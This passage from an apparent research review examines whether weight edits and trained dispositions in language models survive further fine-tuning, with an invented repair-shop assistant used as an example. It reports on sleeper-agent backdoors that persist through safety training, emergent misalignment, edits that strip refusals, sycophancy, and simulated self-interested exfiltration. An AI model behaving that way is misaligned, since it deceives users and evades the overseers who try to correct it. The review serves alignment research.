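| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME's edits usually survived a reworded verb, such as "exemplifies" for "demonstrates", but usually failed when the action was reworded, such as from "cheating" to "bending the rules during an exam". Ripa and Davies explain that ROME used the action as its subject, so rewording the action removes the phrase that supplies the key. MEMIT showed the same weakness when it wrote 300 judgements at once, scoring 0.80 on reworded verbs and 0.26 on reworded actions. In a smaller test with 30 broad actions per theory, ROME scored 0.47 on reworded actions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.30 with GPT2-XL. The larger model may be better at connecting different descriptions of an action, but most of the rewordings still failed.

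Ripa and Davies also suggest that LoRA's lead may mean that moral reasoning is spread more widely through a model than factual knowledge. The results don't establish this, because the lead could also come from LoRA not relying on a subject's key. SERAC and IKE don't rely on one either, and they also did far better than ROME on reworded actions. To support their claim, Ripa and Davies would have to show that LoRA's lead is larger for moral judgements than for facts of similar length.

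The low scores for side effects are weak evidence too. Ripa and Davies measured the absolute change in a word's probability on related prompts, so an edit that doubled the probability of "creativity" from 0.1% to 0.2% for some other kind of misconduct would have a measured side effect of only 0.001.

A model could complete a sentence by calling cheating creative and still refuse to help a student cheat. CounterMoral tests whether an editing method can change what amounts to a fact about an action, so even a perfect score would not show that the model's moral dispositions had changed. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) examines behaviour more directly by editing how language-model agents act in ethical scenarios. It reports that edits can change an agent's behaviour in one scenario and can also shift its moral alignment more generally, for better or worse. If so, edits to actions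 may spread much further than ROME's edits to judgements did. CounterMoral's experiments included no later training.

### Writing an expert's judgement into a model

A way of evaluating things is closer to a disposition, because it has to apply to new cases. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to give LLaMA-3.1-8B the evaluation styles of nine experts who had rated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. For each expert, they used AlphaEdit to edit the model with a few examples, then checked whether it scored other proposals as the expert had.

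After editing, exact agreement rose from 17.9% to 27.9%, and the share of scores off by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, by at most about 5 percentage points. Where LoRA did better, it led by as much as 26 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is useful for small adjustments when the model's judgments are already close to the expert's, but that larger changes need fine-tuning.

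In seven of the nine cases, editing with only the expert's professional background worked better than also including the expert's own criteria. In one of them, adding the criteria lowered agreement by 13 points. The experts wrote these criteria after they scored the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they decided.

The target was also unstable. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Because 37.5% is exactly three eighths, the sample may have been very small. Even so, unlike an edit to the Space Needle's location, which has one right answer by design, an edit to an expert's judgement may have a target that the expert would not reproduce.

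Editing may also have taught the model less than the rise in agreement suggests. If an expert gives 40% of proposals a score of 3, a model that always answers "3" will agree with the expert 40% of the time without evaluating anything. This could explain why the first edit raised average agreement from 16.1% to 21.7%, while further edits never raised it above 25.4%. It could also explain why agreement rose by up to 26 points for technical validity but only 1 for competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues instead attribute this difference to how much outside knowledge each quality requires. To help separate these explanations, researchers could check whether the edited model ranks proposals in the same order as the expert. Lin and colleagues didn't test the effect of later training either.

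### Does it help to know where something is stored?

One plan for changing a goal is to find the part of the network that holds it and edit that part. ROME does something similar for facts. Meng and colleagues chose the layer it edits by causal tracing, which involves adding noise and then restoring internal states. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how strongly tracing implicated a layer and how well ROME worked when applied to that layer.

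Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%.

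ROME leaves little variation to explain, since its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, as well as the tasks of erasing and strengthening a fact, and across all these combinations tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them do. Because each layer adds to the same hidden state, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average.

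Yang and colleagues found that edits work in even more places. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 zsRE facts in 160 places, one at a time, covering five sets of weights in each of its 32 layers. Efficacy was almost perfect in nearly every place, but location mattered more for other results. Edits carried over to rewordings best in the early layers, around layers 3 to 8, while the model's general abilities held up best when training changed a single MLP matrix in a later layer.

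In slides for ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the idea that knowledge is stored locally. It doesn't quite contradict that idea, because a network might store the old answer in a few layers and still be able to learn a new one almost anywhere.

There is less evidence about where dispositions are located. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) told 11 models to answer questions with one of three personalities, and trained probes to identify the personality from the activations. The probes improved rapidly between about layers 5 and 12 and worked well in all later layers, but they may have detected the instruction rather than the model's own disposition. Ju and colleagues also changed the personality by shifting the activations layer by layer as the model wrote. This left the weights unchanged,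 so it doesn't show which weights to edit.

These results complicate the plan to find where a goal is stored and edit it there. Suppose researchers find a layer that strongly affects which kettle program B recommends. If goals are like facts in this respect, that layer may not be the best one to edit. Even if editing it made the program recommend durable kettles, this wouldn't prove that the layer had held the goal, because an edit elsewhere might have worked as well. The old goal could also still be in the network, overridden by the edit, much as the old facts seem to be after ROME edits. An edit to a fact only has to override the old answer for one subject, but an edit to a goal has to work in every situation where the old goal would lead to a different action, including situations that nobody foresaw.

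Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other forms of knowledge or for models with more than 6 billion parameters. A goal could be easier to locate than a fact. In a traditional chess program, every move depends on one scoring rule. If a network's choices all depended on one place in a similar way, an edit there should change its choices in all kinds of situations, while edits of the same size elsewhere should change only some of them. Researchers could test this by editing the place they had found and several random ones, then comparing the model's recommendations for products and commissions not involved in the edit.

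## Whether edited behaviours survive further training

The studies that edited personality traits, moral judgements and experts' opinions did not train the edited models further. Glass and colleagues did, and their paper, accepted at EMNLP 2026, is the closest direct test of whether an edit to a disposition survives ordinary fine-tuning. They edited how briefly models answer and how often they refuse harmful requests, neither of which is a goal.

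### Building a direction into the weights

Glass and colleagues found the direction that embedded steering strengthens for brevity by using prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market". They ran each model on these prompts with and without an instruction to answer very briefly, averaged the hidden states in each condition, and subtracted one average from the other. The direction d is this difference rescaled to length 1.

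Suppose that a matrix W adds the vector Wz to the hidden state. The part of this vector that lies along d is d(dᵀWz). Steering adds a times that part:

W′z = Wz + a·d(dᵀWz)

Since the same formula applies to every z, a single change to the matrix has this effect permanently:

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

If d is (1, 0) and a is 0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3). An output of (0, 3) stays the same because it has no component along d. So the edit can amplify a tendency the model already has, but can't create one.

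The change a·ddᵀW is a column, a·d, times a row, dᵀW, so it has rank one, like a ROME edit. In ROME, the row picks out the key for one subject, and the column is the difference between the new value and the old one. Here, the row measures how much W's output for any given input already lies along the behaviour's direction, and the column is that direction, scaled by a. The edit can therefore affect every token of every text. Glass and colleagues applied it across a range of layers, to the matrices through which the attention and MLP blocks write to the hidden state.

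The strength a varies between layers. Glass and colleagues ran 200 automatic trials to find strengths that shortened the answers while changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts as little as possible. In early tests with a = 1 at every layer, the models produced degenerate text.

### Five models and two kinds of training

Glass and colleagues edited SOLAR-10.7B, Qwen3-14B and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured brevity as the average length of answers to 300 prompts, all of which included an instruction to be very brief, so the test doesn't measure how long a model's answers are by default. To measure refusal, they had another language model judge how many of 100 harmful requests each model declined.

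They then trained copies of each edited model in two ways, both of which could change every weight. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. For RLHF, they used prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and a separate reward model that scored the answers.

They wanted some pressure against the edits, but they did not choose either dataset to undo them. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers, or some 260 examples, are explicit refusals. The RLHF prompts include a similar share of harmful requests, and the reward model gives low scores to answers that comply. Few examples in either dataset directly discourage brevity.

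This table shows how much of each edit's effect was left after training, using the measure of behavioural preservation, P, as a percentage:

| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, RLHF | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 95 | 38 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118 | 109 | 47 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 122 | 102 | 56 | 101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 | 113 | 15 | 98 |
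| SOLAR-10.7B | −3 | 96 | −4 | 89 |
| Mean | 73 | 103 | 31 | 98 |

RLHF left both edits nearly intact. Supervised fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the refusal edit's effect. The models refused 90% of harmful requests before editing, 6% after editing, and 61% after fine-tuning. The brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, but the models differed widely. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it.

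Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit weakens to the extent that the training data oppose it. They also put the unedited models through the same supervised fine-tuning, and the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. They take this as confirmation that refusals returned in the edited models because the training reversed the edit's effect, not because it makes any model refuse more. But four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the requests, so their rates could hardly rise. SOLAR, the only one with room to change, went from 60% to 79%, so the training may well push any model towards refusing. Although its P was slightly negative, the edited SOLAR ended at 62%, still below the unedited SOLAR after the same training.

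Measured against unedited models that had the same training, the refusal edit kept about 39% of its average effect after supervised fine-tuning, and the brevity edit kept about 77% after RLHF. Glass and colleagues don't report this comparison for brevity after supervised fine-tuning. The edited SOLAR's answers went back up to 128 tokens, but if the same training would have lengthened an unedited SOLAR's answers to 180 tokens, the edit still had much of its effect.

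RLHF and supervised fine-tuning used different data and settings, so the better results after RLHF don't show that reinforcement learning itself damages edits less, as Glass and colleagues caution. RLHF ran for about 420 steps, compared with 1,024 for supervised fine-tuning, and its learning rate was ten times lower. It also changed the weights less, with updates about a third of the size along the refusal direction.

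The idea that opposing data causes the loss is plausible, but it rests on only two behaviours and one dataset for each kind of training. It also doesn't explain why Qwen and SOLAR lost their brevity when little in the data opposed it. Ordinary long answers in OpenOrca may have lengthened theirs, but the Llama models trained on the same answers without the same loss. Glass and colleagues suggest varying the share of refusals in the fine-tuning data to test whether the loss grows with that share.

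### The behaviour returned but the edit stayed

The weights changed much less than the behaviour did. Fine-tuning reversed 0.09% of the edit's change to the weights on average, and at most 0.79% in any of the 20 runs. For the refusal edit, supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour on average, but the vector recovery ratio was only 1%. This ratio measures how much of the original strength along d has returned to the matrices.

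Glass and colleagues found no significant correlation between the recovery of the behaviour and the recovery of the weights (r = 0.23, n = 20, p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 20 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the weights' recovery ratio never exceeded 2%, so it varied too little for a correlation to be easy to detect. The weights also reversed most in the run where the behaviour recovered most, SOLAR's refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning. The small size of the reversals is stronger evidence, because losing 1% of an edit is unlikely to explain why most of the old behaviour returned.

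Fine-tuning did change the matrices along the steering direction d, by 1.21% relative to the original weights, compared with 0.55% along an average random direction. But these changes were nearly perpendicular to the pattern that would have undone the edit. In the six runs where Glass and colleagues could compare the two directly, the average cosine similarity was 0.071. That is still several times the typical value for two random vectors with 4,096 entries (about 0.016), so fine-tuning may have moved the weights slightly back towards their original values.

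Behaviour can return without such a reversal. Suppose that later layers shorten an answer by 10 tokens for each unit of the hidden state along d, and that the edit raises this component from 2 units to 4, making the answer 20 tokens shorter. If fine-tuning then halves the later layers' response to 5 tokens per unit, the answer returns to its length before the edit, even though the edited matrix hasn't changed.

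It is not known whether this is what happened. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, says that fine-tuning develops alternative pathways that reduce the edit's effect. The final version makes a weaker claim and states that the experiments did not trace any such pathway. For example, the measurements did not include the matrices that determine what attention reads from the hidden state.

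Subtracting the original edit from a fine-tuned model would be a useful experiment. If the answers stayed the same length, the rest of the network would have stopped responding to the edit. If they became longer than they were before editing, the edit would still be working, and the training would have added a change that counteracts it.

Glass and colleagues call full fine-tuning the worst case for an edit and expect the edited weights to persist under LoRA too. They didn't test this, and even if the weights persist, the behaviour could change. In GPT-J, LoRA damaged AlphaEdit's factual edits far more than full fine-tuning did.

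### A broad disposition from narrow training

Training also puts dispositions into models, and there is more evidence about how long those last. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this effect at OpenAI and found that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also produces it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, misaligned.

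They think the training strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training. One feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. Like the brevity edit, this training may mostly amplify something already in the model.

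A very small change to the weights can produce this effect. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner and colleagues that produced it with a rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix. Turner's group also found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. ROME edits are also rank-one, so a change of the same mathematical form can alter how a model answers many kinds of questions.

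However, the direction in which a rank-one adapter writes may differ from the direction that carries the behaviour through the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.04). Removing the behaviour's direction from the activations at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, but removing it from the adapter's update cut them only to 13%. Later layers must have turned what the adapter wrote into the misaligned behaviour. As with embedded steering, we can't tell from the changed matrix alone how the model will behave.

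The new disposition can spread widely but unevenly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their training domain. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on misaligned data for one task and topic at a time, such as tutoring in medicine. The misalignment spread more easily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic.

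It also doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. The studies that found the effect in much smaller models mostly used bad advice, which Wang and colleagues found more potent than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted only misalignment beyond what training on secure code produced.

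In experiments that trained models to write insecure code, broader misalignment appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it emerged, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. So learning to write insecure code and becoming broadly malicious are partly separate changes.

### How fast the disposition goes away

Emergent misalignment can disappear quickly with further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

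On a broader set of tests, however, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated topic mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original topic does more to reverse what the model learned.

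Askin and colleagues found that training on aligned data from almost any single combination of topic and task brought the rate of broadly misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

But the speed of recovery may depend partly on how the researchers built the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. With a rank-one adapter, misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

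Answer length might also partly explain why behaviour changed so fast in the GPT-4o experiments, although code and health advice are very different data and both worked. Either way, a fast change in behaviour is weak evidence that the underlying disposition has gone.

Blocking a disposition inside the network may not work permanently either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised selected internal features during training on harmful data. This suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned over further passes while the penalty was still in force. The model had apparently learned to produce the same behaviour in another way, much as Glass and colleagues suspect happened with refusal.

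### Hidden triggers and trained values

Some earlier research found trained behaviours that were very hard to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and even adversarial training designed to remove it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made them seem safe in tests.

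One possible reason is that ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger, so training does little to change how the model responds to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because factual edits can also depend on rare phrases, such as "Space Needle", yet they often fade during unrelated training.

By 2026, researchers were finding some deliberately trained behaviours much less durable. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on something closer to a value. They used two published versions of Qwen3-32B that had both learned to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. One had first gone through midtraining, an extra stage of training on synthetic documents. Both were less likely than the original model to commit murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios that tempt a model to act in its own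 interest.

de la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on harmless general instructions with answers in the model's own style. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Meanwhile, both regained some of the scientific reasoning ability that the value training had cost them, so a test of capability alone would have suggested that the extra training was purely beneficial. Each result comes from a single run.

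The instructions had nothing to do with impermanence, but if the answers resembled those of the original Qwen3-32B, training on them would still have pulled the models back towards its way of responding. In a related experiment, mixing such answers into the value training from the start preserved both the values and the reasoning, while adding them afterwards weakened the values.

Midtraining protects values only under some conditions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models relied much less on a motivation from midtraining when the next stage was reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Midtraining was also less effective when the documents only described a behaviour and neither stage included direct examples of it.

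In other cases, a disposition only appears to be lost, because the later training would change any model in the same way. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to follow cues in a prompt less often, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions for 125 steps. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement. But the original Gemma, which hadn't had the consistency training, also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning. When that increase is subtracted, the losses are indistinguishable from zero.

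Traits can also persist when a model repeatedly learns from its own output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave models personas and then repeatedly trained them on documents sampled from the previous version. A "bliss" persona held steady over many cycles when there was enough data, but results were erratic with little data. A "lucky" persona grew stronger when it started from 24 documents, yet faded almost to nothing within six cycles when it started from 26.

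### Learning from many examples

These trained dispositions are only indirect evidence about weight edits, because training shaped them over many examples. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, whereas a ROME edit is computed from a single fact. Even in a rank-one adapter, gradient descent fitted the row and column to thousands of answers. Having the same rank as a ROME edit is therefore no reason to expect such an adapter to last equally long.

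How a model is trained affects how long it retains what it learned. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two training methods can produce equally good performance at first but very different performance after further fine-tuning. Varied wording seems to help. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites earlier findings that models forget a fact faster when they have seen it only in identical wording, and that edits trained with paraphrases last longer. The same paper found that an ability that seems lost can still be recoverable, as its models regained mathematical skills after brief training on chat answers from sources unrelated to mathematics.

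These findings suggest that a disposition learned from thousands of varied examples should outlast one written in from a single prompt. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this pattern well, since it took thousands of examples to create and sometimes little more than a hundred to suppress. Perhaps it fades easily because the original training only strengthened a character the model already had, and harmless training can weaken it. An edit that introduced something new might be more or less durable.

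Embedded steering falls between a ROME edit and training. Like a ROME edit, it changes the weights by a formula, but its direction comes from many prompts and its strengths come from a search that uses the model's behaviour. Glass and colleagues point out that they didn't compare their steered models with models trained to be equally brief. Putting both through the same fine-tuning would show whether a disposition lasts longer when a model learns it from examples.

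## What factual edits predict for edits of goals

Few studies have directly tested edits of dispositions, and even fewer have tested edits of goals, so predictions about goals have to rely mostly on research on factual edits. Not many researchers have published a view on whether those results carry over to goals.

*How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that editing facts may not change what a model is trying to do. In its example, developers want to stop a chatbot from telling people where to find poisonous mushrooms, so they overwrite everything it knows about those mushrooms. If the chatbot's goal was to harm people, it could still exaggerate the benefits of wild mushrooms or claim that governments had wiped out the poisonous ones. It could also relearn the missing facts from a document in the conversation. The post concludes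 that removing information doesn't remove the goal it served. An edit to the goal itself might still work, and the post recommends trying such edits.

Lin and colleagues, who tried to write experts' ways of judging into a model, asked whether such behaviour is localised and stable enough to edit, and concluded "often no, or only partially so". Glass and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that embedded steering is not inherently fragile and that how much of it survives depends on how strongly later training works against it.

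Inferences from factual edits to edits of goals can take at least four forms, concerning decay, accumulation, spread and the survival of the old goal. The numbered arguments below are reconstructions that none of these researchers has defended in this form. The following invented example helps to test them.

### The repair-shop assistant

Customers of an electronics repair shop write to its assistant before they bring in a device. They usually suggest a cause, such as a dead battery, and are right 70% of the time. The assistant seeks approval, so it agrees with almost all of them. Its developers edit it to seek accuracy instead, and it begins to correct the 30% who are wrong. The shop then trains it further on customers' one-to-five-star ratings.

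When the customer is right, both goals lead to the same answer. When the customer is wrong, the average rating depends on when the shop asks for it:

| Time of rating | Assistant agrees with the mistake | Assistant corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the chat | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| After the repair | 2.0 | 4.5 |

### Decay

1. Edited facts fade when developers train a model on unrelated text.
2. Later training affects an edited goal in the same way as an edited fact.
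3. Most later training is unrelated to the model's goal.
4. Therefore, an edited goal will fade too.

The experiments support the first premise for many but not all editors and training tasks. Most edits replaced true facts with false ones, which may have made the edits less durable.

The third premise is much harder to defend. A film review has no bearing on who developed Windows Mobile, but nearly every example of a good answer rewards some way of acting, such as being frank or tactful. In the repair shop, if customers rate the assistant at the end of the chat, agreeing with everyone earns an average of

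0.3 × (4.6 − 3.8) = 0.24 stars

more per conversation than correcting mistakes. If they rate it after the repair, agreeing earns 0.75 stars less. The same conversations can therefore wear the edit away or reinforce it, depending only on when the shop asks for a rating.

The second premise is doubtful because a factual edit matters only when its subject comes up, while the assistant's goal affects its choices in every conversation. Later training therefore has many more chances to weaken or strengthen the goal.

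How fast the ratings change the assistant also depends on how complete the edit was. Reinforcement learning can only reward flattery if the assistant sometimes flatters. Let p be the probability that it agrees with a mistaken customer, and Δ the extra rating it gets for agreeing. In the simplest form of such training, the average push on the log-odds of agreeing, log(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

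p(1 − p)Δ

If the edit leaves p at 30%, this is 0.21Δ. If the edit leaves p at 1%, it is about 0.01Δ, so the push towards flattery starts out about 21 times weaker. Supervised training on saved chats with high ratings would remove this protection, because the chats contain the flattery. This may partly explain why the refusal edit in Glass and colleagues' experiments survived RLHF much better than supervised fine-tuning. Their supervised data included written refusals, whereas RLHF could reward refusals only when the edited models produced them.

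Training that agrees with an edit might strengthen it, as supervised fine-tuning may have done for brevity in two of the Llama models. But SOLAR lost its brevity although little in the data opposed it, so an edited goal could also fade without opposition. We can't tell from the factual results how quickly an edited goal would fade, because those experiments left out the pressure that most training puts on a goal.

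### Accumulation

1. A long series of edits damages a model.
2. Replacing a goal takes a long series of edits.
3. Therefore, replacing a goal by editing will damage the model.

The first premise is true of older editing methods. Newer ones can make thousands of edits before a model collapses, and writing all the edits in one batch avoids much of the problem. Whether the second premise is true depends on how the model represents its goal.

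Suppose the repair shop handles 400 devices with five common faults each, and the developers write a separate correction for every fault. That takes 2,000 edits, enough to ruin many models if made one at a time, and the edits don't cover the next device the shop starts to repair. But if the assistant scores each possible reply by its accuracy plus w times the approval it is likely to earn, the developers only have to set w to zero.

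*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) tested an edit of this second kind on a small model. The model chose between two workshops, one of which the organisers had promised to run. It scored each workshop by the number of people it would help, plus a bonus for a promise. Training had set the bonus at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, and Ji changed these to 2.5 and 4.5. The edited model should then break an ordinary promise only if the other workshop would help at least three more people, and a formal pledge only if it would help at least five more.

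| Test | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary promise when the other workshop helps 1–2 more people | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Breaks it to help 3–6 more | 8.3 | 100.0 |
| Keeps a formal pledge when the other workshop helps 1–4 more | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Breaks it to help 5–6 more | 0.0 | 83.3 |

Changing two numbers was enough to change the model's priorities. The remaining failures with formal pledges occurred when the model misread how many people a workshop would help. But Ji had designed the model so that these two numbers controlled the trade-off. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find such numbers in an ordinary language model.

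Other researchers hope to find something similar. According to the 2023 post, John Wentworth's "Retargeting the Search" suggests that, given perfect interpretability tools and a few other assumptions, someone could align a model by redirecting its search towards a new target. *turning off lights with model editing*, another Alignment Forum post, gives a simple example from a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Researchers found a neuron that seemed to control the brightness of the lamps and could turn the lamps off by changing its activation.

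Some evidence suggests that a language model's dispositions also depend on a few directions, since a rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited itself to stop running out of space before it finished its answers. It removed 5% of one direction from two matrices in one layer. After the edit, 276 answers that had run out of space finished correctly, but 235 that had finished correctly ran out of space, so the net improvement was small.

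*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for such directions before any harmful training. A 14-billion-parameter model read the same replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. For each of four unrelated topics, the paper kept the four directions in which the model's activations differed most between the two readings. The overlap between topics averaged 0.51, on a scale where unrelated directions would score below 0.001. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

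However, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found no single "evilness" direction across its datasets and concluded that the misalignment features it studied were specific to each domain. A disposition may therefore depend on a few directions in some cases and many in others.

A one-step goal edit could become a series of edits if the developers repeat it whenever the old behaviour returns. Suppose each edit strengthens a direction by half, as in embedded steering with a = 0.5. Glass and colleagues found that later training leaves the weight change almost intact, so the edits would multiply. After ten edits, the matrix's output along that direction would be about 58 times its original size (1.5¹⁰). Even then, the edited behaviour might not return, because Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the same direction again would not reverse the change if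 training had restored the old behaviour by another route.

The number of edits may also matter because of its effect on a model's identity. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that small factual edits usually leave that identity intact, but that large or repeated changes to a model's tone, worldview or moral views can create a distinctly different agent. A goal edit is meant to do something like this, so the change isn't necessarily damage, but developers should test the edited assistant much as they would test a new one.

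### Spread

1. An edited fact often fails to change the facts that depend on it.
2. A goal is connected to the behaviour that serves it in the same way as a fact is connected to its consequences.
3. Therefore, an edited goal will leave much of the behaviour that served the old goal unchanged.

The first premise is true of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but training on varied synthetic documents spreads facts much further. *One Mask to Rule Them All* attributes the poor spread of ROME's and MEMIT's edits to the fact that they suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. Poor spread may therefore be a problem with these methods rather than with weight changes in general.

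Whether the second premise is true depends on how the model chooses its actions. If the repair-shop assistant works out each reply from its goal, a new goal will change its replies about every device, including ones its developers never considered. But the assistant may also have learned habits that used to earn approval, such as opening with "Great question" or quoting an optimistic repair time. If it produces these without using the goal, they could continue after the goal is edited, much as a model can still name the old currency after an edit to which country someone lives in.

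Research suggests that trained dispositions can spread widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) describes a survey in which experts found it highly unexpected that narrow training could make a model broadly misaligned. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

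Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this kind of spread. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic, then tested them on others. They found that the rates on trained and new topics approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly an increase on the trained topic carries over to the new one, and α shifts the line up or down.

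For unsafe advice, the slope depended on which layers they trained. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose α is zero in both cases and 90% of the medical answers are unsafe. The equation then predicts that 79% of the do-it-yourself answers will be unsafe if they trained the early layers and 68% if they trained the late ones.

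Whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained early or late layers, their models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that sycophancy carried over strongly to untrained topics, and more strongly than an "evil" character did.

This is encouraging for the repair-shop edit, because seeking approval is close to sycophancy. If sycophancy is a single tendency across topics, weakening it for batteries might weaken it for screens too. However, these experiments trained sycophancy into models rather than removing it. There is some evidence that removal could also spread, since Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for truthfulness improved accuracy outside the training topic. It is also unclear whether a single weight edit would spread as far as training on many examples.

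Even an edit that generalizes widely may generalize the wrong behavior. In another experiment, Ji edited 12 small models to choose the workshop that would help more people, regardless of promises. The edit made each model answer "Which option should the group choose?" with the computation it already used for "Which option helps more people?" It succeeded in every test case where keeping a promise conflicted with helping more people. Ji then checked the same answers against a different rule, under which the group should keep a promise unless breaking it would help at least three more people. The unedited models had kept every promise that this rule required, and the edited models kept none of them.

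The repair-shop edit could go wrong in a similar way. An assistant that contradicts every customer would get a perfect score on a test in which every customer is wrong. So the developers also need to test it with customers who are right, on devices not involved in the edit.

### Survival of the old goal

1. A model often still encodes the old fact after an edit, and researchers can recover it.
2. An edit to a goal also suppresses the old goal without removing it.
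3. Therefore, later training or a clever prompt may bring the old goal back.

The masking experiments support the first premise for ROME and MEMIT, although ordinary fine-tuning has seldom brought an old fact back.

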